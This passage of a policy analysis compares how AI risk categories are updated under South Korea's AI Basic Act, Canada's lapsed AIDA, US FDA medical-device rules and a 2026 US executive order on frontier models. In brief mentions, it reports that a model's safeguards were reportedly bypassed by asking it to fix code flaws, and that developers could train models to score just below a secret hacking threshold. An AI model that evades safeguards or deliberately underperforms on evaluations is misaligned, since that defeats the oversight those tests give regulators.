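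Adding fields to the list would solve none of this, because hiring and loans are already on it. The government could perhaps help by clarifying the definition of an AI business in the decree, but the word "provide" is in the Act itself.

### A power on paper

The government does not appear to have used the open clause. The ministry's summary of the original decree describes criteria for applying the ten fields but no new field. The government amended the decree in July 2026 to carry out other changes to the Act. For instance, the amendment added job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the Seoul region to the groups whose access to AI deserves special attention, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). At the end of August, Lee still counted ten fields.

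The government can act quickly. The ministry published its draft of the July amendment on 21 May, and the changes took effect two months later. By contrast, a new area heading in the EU's list might not become law until 2030.

There may have been little need for an eleventh field in ten months, since the ten are broad and the words "such as" broaden one of them further. But Jeon Jong-deok, a member of the small Progressive Party, and ten colleagues have already proposed classifying AI that strongly influences job placement, task allocation and personnel management as high-impact. Their proposal would clearly cover an agent that gives slow drivers fewer hours.

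They proposed it as an amendment to the Act, although the government could do the same by decree. Legislators outside the government can introduce a bill but can't issue a decree, so an open clause helps them only if ministers agree with them. A later government would also find it harder to remove a field written into the Act than one added by decree.

Jeon's bill was one of nine that legislators introduced between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (Ahn, 2026). Another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. A third would let the state designate high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety. Those two bills address problems that the open clause can't fix well, because it only adds fields.

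### Canada's empty category

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was one part of Bill C-27, which was mostly about privacy. It would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact systems", monitor them, publish plain descriptions of them and report serious harm to the minister. It defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria in regulations, which the cabinet was to write after the bill became law.

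A company could therefore learn from the bill that breaking these duties might cost it 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher, but not whether the duties would apply to it. Members of Parliament also could not tell whether they were voting to regulate a few dozen medical and policing systems or most of the software that Canadian employers used.

Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, and others criticised how much the bill left to regulations. They also objected that the industry minister, whose job included promoting Canadian AI companies, would oversee the rules. The bill provided for an AI and data commissioner, but the commissioner would have been an official in the minister's department.

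The government answered some of this in a companion document in March 2023. It said regulations would let the rules keep up with the technology and match those of other countries. It listed factors for identifying high-impact systems, such as the severity and scale of possible harm, whether people could opt out, and whether another law already covered the risk. It also named likely examples, including software that screens people for jobs or services, biometric systems, and systems that influence behavior on a large scale.

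The companion document made the government's intentions much clearer, but it had no legal force, so a later cabinet could have chosen different criteria. It also showed that the method would not be fast at first. The regulations were planned to take effect two years after the bill passed, so nothing would have applied before 2025. The government allowed six months for consultation, a year for drafting, three months for comments on the draft and three more before the regulations took effect.

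### Seven classes, then nothing

ChatGPT came out five months after the bill was introduced. In the autumn of 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told the parliamentary committee studying the bill that he wanted major changes, and he sent it the wording on 28 November. The committee had already begun hearing witnesses, some of whom had prepared comments on the text he planned to rewrite.

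The amendments put seven classes of high-impact use in a schedule to the Act:

- decisions about employment, including hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal
- decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, and at what price
- biometric identification without consent, and biometric assessment of behavior or state of mind
- moderating or ranking content on social media and search engines
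- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and tribunals about individuals
- helping police use their powers

The amended bill let legislators see what they were voting for, but the cabinet could still have changed the schedule by regulation, almost as quickly as under the original bill. An analysis from NYCU, a Taiwanese university, compares South Korea's definition of high-impact AI with the Canadian one. South Korea's law resembles the amended bill because both start from a statutory list and let the executive add to it.

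Champagne also proposed duties for general-purpose systems, those designed for many fields and purposes, including ones their developers had not thought of. Developers would have had to assess and reduce risks before release, regardless of how customers later used the system. Like the EU, Canada would have had a second classification, but without a compute threshold, so a small company's general chatbot could have had the same kind of duties as the most advanced models.

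The committee had not finished its work on the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced on 6 January 2025 that he would resign. Parliament was prorogued the same day, which ended every government bill still under consideration. The AI rules had been before Parliament for more than two and a half years.

The flexible definition did not speed the bill's passage and may have slowed it. Critics had to argue about what the regulations might contain, and then everyone had to restart the debate when the amendments came. Some of the delay had other causes, including disputes over the bill's privacy provisions.

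Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said that he would not reintroduce the old bill in full and wanted less emphasis on regulation. By the end of that year, the government had not introduced a successor. Some of what the bill would have covered is addressed by narrower measures. A voluntary code from September 2023 calls for developers of advanced generative systems to test them and manage their risks. Quebec requires companies to tell people about fully automated decisions. Since January 2026, larger employers in Ontario that use AI to screen applicants have had to say so in job advertisements.

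A 2019 federal directive uses a questionnaire to sort automated decisions by government departments into four impact levels. Officials have revised it several times without going to Parliament, which is the best Canadian evidence that an executive will maintain categories it controls. But the directive governs the government's own conduct, and revising it does not impose costs or fines on private companies.

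### Speed and consent

The strongest practical reason to leave categories to the executive is that mistakes become easier to correct. By Collingridge's standard, a field that the cabinet can add in two months and remove just as quickly is much better than one that needs a new statute. Ministries also know their own sectors. South Korea's science ministry plans to settle the detailed criteria for each field with the responsible ministry, and health officials presumably know more about diagnostic software than most legislators do.

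The democratic objection is that the legislature should decide whom to regulate, because that decision determines which companies pay for compliance and which people get protection. South Korea's constitution limits delegation by requiring an Act to define the scope of any matter it leaves to a decree. The AI Act's reference to life, physical safety and basic rights provides some definition, though almost any harmful use of AI could fit it. Canadian courts let Parliament delegate very broadly, so the original bill was probably constitutional, but that did not answer the complaint that Parliament was being asked to approve a law without knowing whom it would regulate.

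Delegation also lets the government of the day decide what the category covers. South Korea's ministry said its decree focused on promoting AI "rather than regulating". A ministry with that priority may not use the open clause even when a new danger is plain. It can also narrow the category without removing any field, by setting a demanding test for serious risk. The National Assembly can't veto a decree, whereas EU legislators can block a delegated act.

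Many of the complaints in South Korea are about uncertainty. Choi Kyoungjin, a law professor at Gachon University, told Financial News (2026) that "what is worse than strict regulation is unclear regulation", and gave the definition of high-impact AI as the main example. According to Cho, Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, wants the Act or a binding decree to set the criteria for a "significant impact", because ministry notices are too weak a basis. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the US think tank ITIF, recommends that legislators narrow the definitions and the ministry write practical rules.

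A statutory list that the executive can extend meets most of the democratic objection, because legislators have voted on the original list. The procedure would be fairer with a fixed delay before any new field took effect, so that companies had more than a day to read the final rules. Even with a year's delay, South Korea's procedure would be several times faster than amending the EU's headings.

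The ministry caused the delays of 2026, as it needed no vote to finish its notices or revise its guidelines. If the revised guidelines are delayed until mid-2027 and the waiver of fines ends in January, companies could face penalties under criteria that the ministry has already decided to replace. The ministry can avoid this by extending the waiver, which would not require anyone's permission because it promised "at least" a year.

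## US medical-device law: fifty years of classifying by intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sorted medical devices by intended use since Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in May 1976, so its record is the longest test of how such categories hold up. By comparison, South Korea's science ministry has applied its AI categories for less than a year.

Over the past fifty years, Congress and the FDA have developed ways to create a category for a new device, move devices between categories and approve software updates in advance. These methods deal fairly well with uses that the existing categories don't cover and with risks that change. They do much less to address chatbots, which have no fixed purpose and which their makers say are not for diagnosis or treatment.

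### Three classes and a strict default

Under US law, a product is a medical device if it is intended, broadly, to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A flat wooden stick is a device if a company sells it for holding down patients' tongues, but not if it sells the same stick for ice lollies. The FDA then puts each kind of device in one of three classes.

| Class | Example | What the maker must do |
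|---|---|---|
| I, low risk | Tongue depressor | Follow general rules on labelling, registration and incident reports, usually with no review before sale |
| II, moderate risk | Blood-pressure monitor | Also meet special controls for that kind of device, and usually show the FDA that it matches one already on sale |
| III, high risk | Pacemaker | Prove to the FDA that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials |

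Makers bring most class II devices to market by showing that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, called the predicate. A new device with no predicate automatically falls into class III, even if it is fairly harmless.

In 1997 Congress created the De Novo process, which lets a maker ask the FDA to put a new kind of device in class I or II instead of class III, the default. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category with its own controls, and competitors can then use the device as a predicate. In April 2018 the FDA did this for IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, without a doctor interpreting the images. In a study of 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it.

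Class III approval is slow and expensive, so the strict default gives companies a reason to point out missing categories. Under the EU's AI Act, a use missing from the list usually starts in the lowest tier, so no company gains by pointing it out.

The FDA can also reclassify a whole category when it learns more about the risk. Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms was in class III until January 2020, when the FDA moved it to class II with special controls. The change took almost 20 months from the proposal and needed no vote in Congress. The FDA had to find only that the special controls would keep the software reasonably safe and effective, which is an easier test than the AI Act's rule that removing a use must not lower the overall level of protection.

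### Deciding what a product is for

Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends on what the provider says in its own materials. The FDA can also consider a product's design, how the maker distributes it and what the maker knows about how people use it. Since 2021, however, FDA regulations have said that the agency will not infer a new use for an authorised device solely because the maker knows that health professionals use it for that purpose.

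The FDA's view of a product can change quickly. WHOOP marketed its wristband's blood-pressure estimates as a wellness feature. In July 2025 the FDA warned WHOOP that the feature was a medical device however it was marketed, because estimating blood pressure was "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued guidance that lets such products count as wellness products if they are non-invasive, are marketed without medical claims and do not guide treatment. Gonzalez and Newberger had considered the warning legally weak, but in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) they describe the new policy as a swing to the opposite extreme. They also note that the FDA did not ask for public comment first.

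Congress has removed some software from the definition of a device altogether. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excludes certain software for hospital administration, healthy living, patient records, and storing or displaying data. It also excludes software that helps with clinical decisions, if it meets the four conditions explained in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

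- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

For example, a program that gives a doctor a list of approved treatments for a patient's asthma can meet all four.

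Until January 2026, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a doctor a single answer or a patient's risk score for a disease. It now chooses not to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For instance, a program can estimate a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test without review. Software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours still needs review, because a doctor making an urgent decision has little time to check the reasoning.

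Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes these as helpful clarifications rather than a fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger are more worried that doctors will use risk scores that nobody has properly validated. The FDA could withdraw the concession without new legislation. The 2016 Act also lets it bring decision-support software back under device law if it finds the software reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. That power could help with the changed-risk mismatch if, for example, doctors stopped checking the software's recommendations.

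### Approving changes in advance

A maker normally needs a new FDA review before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is reasonable for a redesigned insulin pump but awkward for an image classifier that improves whenever it is retrained, because the maker has to choose between frequent reviews and an outdated product.

A predetermined change control plan solves this by having the FDA review the changes before the maker carries them out. The plan has three parts:

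1. The maker describes each change it expects to make.
2. It sets out a protocol for making and testing each change, including the data it will use, the results a new version must achieve and how it will tell users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The maker submits the plan with its application for the device, and the FDA authorises both. The maker can then carry out the listed changes without applying again if it follows the protocol. The ordinary rules still apply to any other change.

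Suppose a firm sells software that analyzes retinal photographs to help clinics identify which people with diabetes should see an eye specialist. The firm's plan allows it to retrain the classifier twice a year and support one more camera. The software's purpose, patient population and yes-or-no output will stay the same.

The firm reserves photographs of 2,000 eyes, 400 of them diseased, for testing and never trains on them. A new version must detect at least 88% of the diseased eyes and clear at least 90% of the healthy ones. It must also detect at least 85% of the diseased eyes photographed with each camera. According to the impact assessment, patients whose disease is missed could lose their sight, and false alarms would fill specialists' clinics.

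The first retrained version detects 364 of the 400 diseased eyes and clears 1,456 of the 1,600 healthy ones, which is 91% in both cases. But it detects only 41 of the 50 diseased eyes photographed with the new camera, or 82%, so the firm can't release it. The firm adds more training photographs from that camera. The next version detects 44 of the 50, or 88%, and still meets the other limits, so the firm releases it without another application to the FDA.

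The FDA should probably have asked for a stricter plan, with more photographs from each camera and new ones for every retest. With only 50 photographs, a score of 88% is compatible with a true detection rate from about 76% to 94%. A firm that keeps retesting new versions on the same photographs may eventually pass by luck.

### Replacing a general-purpose model

The retinal software fits a change plan because its task is narrow and the firm controls the classifier. Suppose instead that the FDA authorises an assistant that answers patients' questions after heart surgery and runs on a general-purpose model rented from another company. That company then announces that it will replace the model.

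The assistant's maker would struggle to describe this change in advance, because it doesn't know when the next model will arrive or how that model will differ. Testing is also harder because the assistant can write almost anything, whereas the retinal software can give only two answers. A new model might do better on a thousand test questions but worse on a dangerous combination of drugs that none of them covered.

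A change plan also has to keep the device within its intended use. A more capable model might start adjusting doses based on a photograph of a patient's pill box, a function the FDA never reviewed. The maker could try to block this, but might not discover the ability until a patient used it.

Some replacements could still fit a plan. If the maker used the rented model only to mark patients' messages as urgent or not, it could test each new model on the same kind of messages and apply fixed limits, much as the retinal firm does.

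In August 2026 the FDA suggested a partial remedy in a discussion paper. Model companies could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models, which device makers could cite with permission. The information could include commitments about updates, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*. Filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to prove that their products were safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA would therefore still classify the finished device, even where the model was the main source of danger. A model company with few medical customers may see little reason to take part.

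### Medical advice without a medical claim

A man tells a chatbot that his chest has felt tight since lunch, and it replies that he probably has heartburn and should take an antacid. The chatbot is a medical device if its maker sells it for checking heart symptoms. If the maker instead sells it as a general assistant and disclaims medical use, the FDA in practice leaves it alone, even though its advice is the same.

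Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep a model from acting like a medical device. They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 scenarios from cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. They told each model that the FDA had not authorised it, so it could support a professional's judgment but not direct it. In particular, the model was not to give specific diagnoses or treatments in an emergency.

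In each scenario, the researchers first asked about preventive care, then about an emergency such as sepsis or an opioid overdose, and finally posed as a desperate intern who didn't know what to do. They ran each scenario five times, so each model gave 25 responses to each kind of request. They repeated the experiment with 48 examples from the FDA's guidance added to the instructions.

| Request | Device-like responses, GPT-4 | Device-like responses, Llama-3 |
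|---|---|---|
| Preventive care, final answers | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency, with or without the examples | 100% | 52% |
| Desperate intern, without the examples | 80% | 36% |
| Desperate intern, with the examples | 68% | 76% |

Neither set of instructions reliably prevented device-like advice. The added examples had opposite effects on the two models when the intern asked for help, but with 25 responses from five scenarios, those differences may be due to chance. Both models were versions from 2024, and newer models may follow such instructions better.

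"Device-like" advice is not necessarily harmful. Bystanders are routinely advised to give naloxone for an opioid overdose, and a model that withheld this advice would be more dangerous. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but Llama-3's suggestions in their table included aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin does not treat anaphylaxis or an overdose, and giving it for a stroke before a brain scan is risky because it can make bleeding worse.

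The study shows that a maker's stated purpose can be a poor guide to what a model will do. It does not show that either company was selling an illegal device, because whether a product is a device under the law depends on its intended use rather than its output. Weissman and colleagues suggest that the FDA may need a way to authorise "generalized" decision support that is not tied to one condition, though they acknowledge that nobody knows the best way to test something so broad.

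### What the FDA has done about generative AI

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, met in November 2024 to discuss generative AI devices, from testing before sale to monitoring afterwards. It met again in November 2025 to discuss mental health. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations*, experts wanted the FDA to distinguish medical devices more clearly from wellness products, and products sold directly to consumers from those that doctors prescribe and supervise. MedTech Dive reported that one speaker warned that some commercial chatbots falsely claimed to be therapists.

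OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA issued its guidance on wellness and decision support. Anthropic followed with Claude for Healthcare on 11 January. Both products let users connect their medical records, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*.

The guidance gives these products no clear exemption. The 2016 exclusion for decision support covers only software for health professionals, and the FDA says that software that makes recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device. The agency often chooses not to enforce the rules for low-risk software, but this does not change the definition.

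By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. The agency had admitted some generative AI products to a pilot that lets companies collect data on real patients without premarket authorisation. One of these products provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 contains 26 questions but no proposed rules. It rates risk by how independently a product acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not explain how these ratings relate to the three device classes, or which generative products count as devices. Covington thinks a formal policy could be months or years away,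 judging by how long the FDA took over earlier AI devices.

| Step | Advance approval of updates | Rules for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| First public discussion | Discussion paper, 2019 | Committee meeting, November 2024 |
| Proposal | Action plan, 2021 | Discussion paper, 18 August 2026 |
| Decision | Act of Congress, December 2022 | None by early December 2026 |
| Application | From 2020, in individual authorisations | None |

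The FDA approved its first change plans almost three years before Congress expressly authorised them, and it finished its guidance on plans for AI in December 2024. It could develop a policy on generative AI the same way, by authorising one product and treating it as a precedent. European regulators have already approved a narrow generative AI product. In 2025, Prof. Valmed became the first language-model product certified as a medical device in Europe, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*. It uses a ChatGPT model to answer doctors' questions from a curated medical database.

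The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Monitoring would matter more for generative devices because, as she points out, their performance may drift even when nobody has made a distinct change that would trigger a new check.

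### Restraint and its critics

In January 2026, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, defended a light approach to products that simply provide information, like ChatGPT or Google. "We're not going to outrun that lion", he said, according to MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*. He did not want to shut down a product over one inaccurate result, and thought the FDA should promote such tools while guarding against major safety problems.

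This is a reasonable argument about scale, because no agency can review every answer a chatbot gives. Without a chatbot, many users would realistically search the web or go without advice rather than see a doctor. But device law does not require the FDA to check individual answers. The agency could test how a product handles common emergencies and require the maker to report serious harm.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber wants the FDA not to regulate software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health supports medical care rather than replacing it, and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

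Quincy Martin and Alex Peile reject that disclaimer in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026). They argue that OpenAI knows people ask its chatbots about their symptoms, and that a product without guardrails against such use is designed for that use. The second claim goes too far, because if the absence of a restriction were enough to prove intent, almost any general chatbot would be a medical device, and perhaps a search engine would be too.

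Their case is stronger for ChatGPT Health. OpenAI gave it a medical name, built it to read patients' records and promises help with test results. The FDA can use these design and marketing choices as evidence of intended use. The 2021 limit on inferring intended use from a maker's knowledge would not clearly protect OpenAI, because it concerns authorised devices and what health professionals do with them.

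Other critics focus on harm. ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, ranked misuse of AI chatbots as the top health-technology hazard of 2026, according to eMarketer's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) cites suicides among the documented harms and argues that chatbots acting as therapists should meet device standards whatever their makers call them. As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have taken action against a general chatbot for its medical advice.

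### What other AI laws could borrow

A specialist agency is the most useful part of the American system. FDA staff can judge whether 50 retinal photographs are enough, and they see many similar products. A general AI regulator would need comparable knowledge of hiring, lending and policing, so other countries may do better to let the authorities that already supervise each field regulate AI there.

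Product-by-product review also helps, but devices can pass it with little clinical evidence. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, which found that 24% had no clinical performance study and that only 2% of the studies were randomised trials. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* reports on another study, which found that just three of 1,357 AI devices had been tested for whether they improved patients' health. The researchers partly blame the predicate system, because it lets a new device reach the market by resembling an earlier one, even if the evidence for the earlier device was weak.

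This kind of review would be hard to extend to everything people build on general-purpose models. *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep* found more than 1,000 customised health chatbots in OpenAI's store. Over half used the title of a health profession in their names or descriptions, and none had FDA approval.

Incident reporting would be easier to copy in AI law. Device makers must tell the FDA when they learn that a product may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and these reports can justify recalling the device or moving it to a stricter class. Makers of chatbots outside device law have no such duty, so the FDA has less evidence about the products it has decided not to regulate. The EU has the same problem with many self-help chatbots. Legislators could require incident reports from the makers of any widely used chatbot without first deciding whether it is a medical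 product.

The strict default for new devices would be valuable elsewhere too, but it applies only to products that count as devices. A company that makes no medical claim can avoid class III, De Novo and change plans. One lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by sticking to administrative work. That is sensible when a firm limits what its product does, but the maker of a general chatbot may change only how it describes the product.

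Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare providers, including doctors' organisations, want the FDA to hold technology companies accountable for the safety of their generative devices, because the companies are best placed to evaluate them. That would help patients whose doctors use an authorised product, but not people who ask a general chatbot about their symptoms.

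State law may also reach that chatbot through professional licensing. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general sued a companion-chatbot company, alleging among other things that some of its chatbots gave minors mental-health advice without a professional degree, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care*. A Florida man has accused OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Licensing laws were written for people, and a court may decide that they don't apply to software. If they do apply, the company will have to defend the advice its chatbot gave, and a disclaimer may not be a sufficient defence.

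## Comparing the ways of updating risk categories

The speed of updates to risk categories has depended more on whether someone in power wanted the change than on the official procedure. EU legislators used their slowest procedure, ordinary legislation, to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban applied within a year of the scandal that prompted it. The Commission has not yet changed anything with its quicker power to edit Annex III. South Korea's cabinet can probably add a field by decree within a few months, but it doesn't appear to have added one.

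### How long each method took

| Method | Case | First sign of a gap | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary legislation | EU ban on sexual images | Around New Year 2026 | Applied 2 December 2026 | 11 months |
| Ordinary legislation | EU rules for general-purpose models | November 2021 | Applied 2 August 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Ordinary legislation | Colorado's replacement law | May 2024 | Applies 1 January 2027 | 2 years 7 months |
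| Delegated editing of a list | Therapy chatbots in Annex III | Consultations from May 2025 | Commission left the list unchanged, May 2026 | No rule |
| Delegated editing of a list | FDA's move of mammogram software to class II | Not dated | Decided January 2020 | Almost 20 months from the proposal |
| Reinterpretation by guidance | EU guidelines on multi-purpose systems | November 2021 | Draft, May 2026 | Not final after 5 years |
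| Reinterpretation by guidance | FDA policy on wellness wristbands | July 2025 | Issued January 2026 | 6 months |
| Open definition, case by case | South Korean rulings on single products | A company's request | None published | 30 to 60 days allowed |
| Executive decree | South Korea's amendment of July 2026 | Draft, May 2026 | In force, but no new field | 2 months from the draft |
| Numerical threshold | EU's 10^25 operations | July 2025 at the latest | Unchanged | No rule after 16 months |
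| Pre-approved change plan | FDA's plans for software updates | Discussion paper, 2019 | First plans authorised, 2020 | About a year |

These times are only roughly comparable because they depend on what counts as the first sign. The EU's ban, for example, took more than seven years if we count from the first well-known undressing app. An unused power is not necessarily a failure, since South Korea may not have needed an eleventh field yet.

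Something sped up each of the quick changes. EU legislators were already considering a bill, the FDA skipped public comment on its wellness policy, and device makers wanted change plans because the plans spared them repeated reviews. A faster procedure would not have removed the obstacles to the other two changes. Nobody with much influence gains when the Commission adds therapy chatbots to a list, and governments that agree the compute threshold is outdated disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

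### What each method can change

| Method | What it can add | Can it shrink a category? | Evidence required | Certainty for firms | Mismatch it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary legislation | Uses, fields and kinds of system | Yes | None | High, if the dates hold | All four |
| Delegated editing of a list | Uses in existing fields | Yes, though the EU's test is strict | In the EU, a risk comparable with listed uses | High | Missing use, changed risk |
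| Reinterpretation by guidance | Nothing formally, but it can stretch existing terms | Yes | None | Low until a court agrees | No fixed purpose, changed risk |
| Open definition, case by case | Uses in listed fields | Yes, one product at a time | Facts about one product | Low before a ruling | No fixed purpose, some missing uses |
| Executive decree | Uses and fields | Partly | A significant effect on life, safety or rights | High, but possibly at a day's notice | Missing use |
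| Numerical threshold | More models of a kind already covered | Yes | Technical progress | High | Wrong unit, in part |
| Pre-approved change plan | New versions of one product | No | Test results against limits set beforehand | High | Changed risk, for narrow products |

Only legislation can fix all four mismatches, and legislators don't need any particular evidence to pass it. The Commission can add a use to the list only by showing that it is about as risky as those already there. There are sound democratic reasons for this difference, but it leaves the Commission with the least freedom to act on evidence, even though it is the body best able to gather it, with far more staff than a parliamentary committee.

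The FDA can start with strict classifications because it can move a whole group of devices to a lower class once it understands them. The Commission faces a stricter test for removing a use from Annex III, which makes every addition close to permanent. An easier test for removal might make the Commission more willing to add uses.

The methods that give firms the most certainty are also the narrowest. A developer can check its training compute against a legal threshold in minutes, but training compute doesn't show how customers will use the model. Colorado's open definition covers a landlord who scores tenants with a chatbot, but she may not learn whether the score "materially" influenced her decision until the attorney general investigates.

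Publishing individual decisions can narrow that gap. Under the FDA's De Novo process, one company's application updates the law for its competitors too, whereas a private ruling from South Korea's ministry would help only the company that asked. If the ministry published its rulings with trade secrets removed, they would gradually form a practical guide to the ten fields without an amendment to the Act.

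### A threshold that nobody outside can see

All of these methods start from a category that a legislature or agency has announced, but in June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models without such a category.

In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had powerful hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer such a model for government study for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

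Ten days later, Anthropic received an export-control directive covering two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos lacked some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own employees. It switched both models off for all customers instead of sorting them by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

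The directive gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed officials had heard that users could get around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models could find the same flaws. It had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but no agreed standard existed for outsiders to check its account against.

The Commerce Department withdrew the restriction on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Anthropic had added more safeguards in the meantime, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

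OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. It reportedly got approval for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that once companies have seen what happened to Anthropic, a framework is voluntary in name only. That seems true of the largest developers, however the order is worded.

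The best thing about this approach is its speed. The government forced a withdrawal about two months after the Mythos announcement, while the EU took almost four years to apply rules to the most capable models. The government also acted on the model itself, whatever customers were using it for, which addresses the wrong-unit mismatch. It reversed the decision within three weeks, so the measure was easy to undo, as Collingridge recommended.

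But Collingridge also wanted mistakes to be easy to discover, and here the American approach does badly. The administration finalised its framework in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents. In early November the government declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

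Secrecy affects companies unequally. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the large developers have read the rules, while the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework also excludes open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so a freely downloadable Chinese model with the same hacking ability as a reviewed model would face no review.

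Customers are affected too. A recruitment firm whose CV-ranking tool ran on Fable 5 would have lost the tool that Friday evening, even though nobody considered CV ranking a threat to national security. From December 2027, a European firm that had to replace its model so suddenly might also lose its exemption from the AI Act's high-risk duties.

Keeping the hacking test secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. But the government could publish the procedure, including who decides, how long a review may take and how a company can appeal, without revealing the test questions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June withdrawal "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", and a published procedure would address much of that complaint.

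Anthropic and the Center for American Progress accept that the government may need power to stop a dangerous model, but they want Congress to set the terms. Just Security argues that a compulsory permit scheme would need a basis in statute, which the order does not claim to have. Passing a statute would take longer than issuing a directive, but officials could then act under the statute just as quickly.

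### Duties triggered by what a model can do

The American framework is a secret version of an older proposal to attach duties to measured capability. Under a public version, a developer might have to guard a model against theft and limit access to it once the model could break into a defended computer network unaided. The duties would apply only to models that showed this capability in testing, whatever their size. More efficient training methods, which make compute thresholds outdated, would not make this category outdated.

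Testing a model's capabilities doesn't give the early warning that compute does, so a developer could spend a large sum on a model before learning which rules apply. The classification can also change after release, since further training or better tools may give the model abilities that the first test did not detect.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests treating any trigger, whether a published number or a classified assessment, as a screen. A model that meets the trigger would get closer scrutiny, including tests for dangerous abilities and checks on later changes. Officials would also consider how the developer releases the model and how many people it reaches, and would have authority to update the criteria. This keeps some of the early warning that compute provides, although the screen could still miss a small model.

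A law based on measurement also has to state how much risk is too much. Levy and Perl found no major framework that does so in numbers. They propose that an authority set a maximum failure rate for a defined range of inputs and that developers prove statistically that their systems stay below it.

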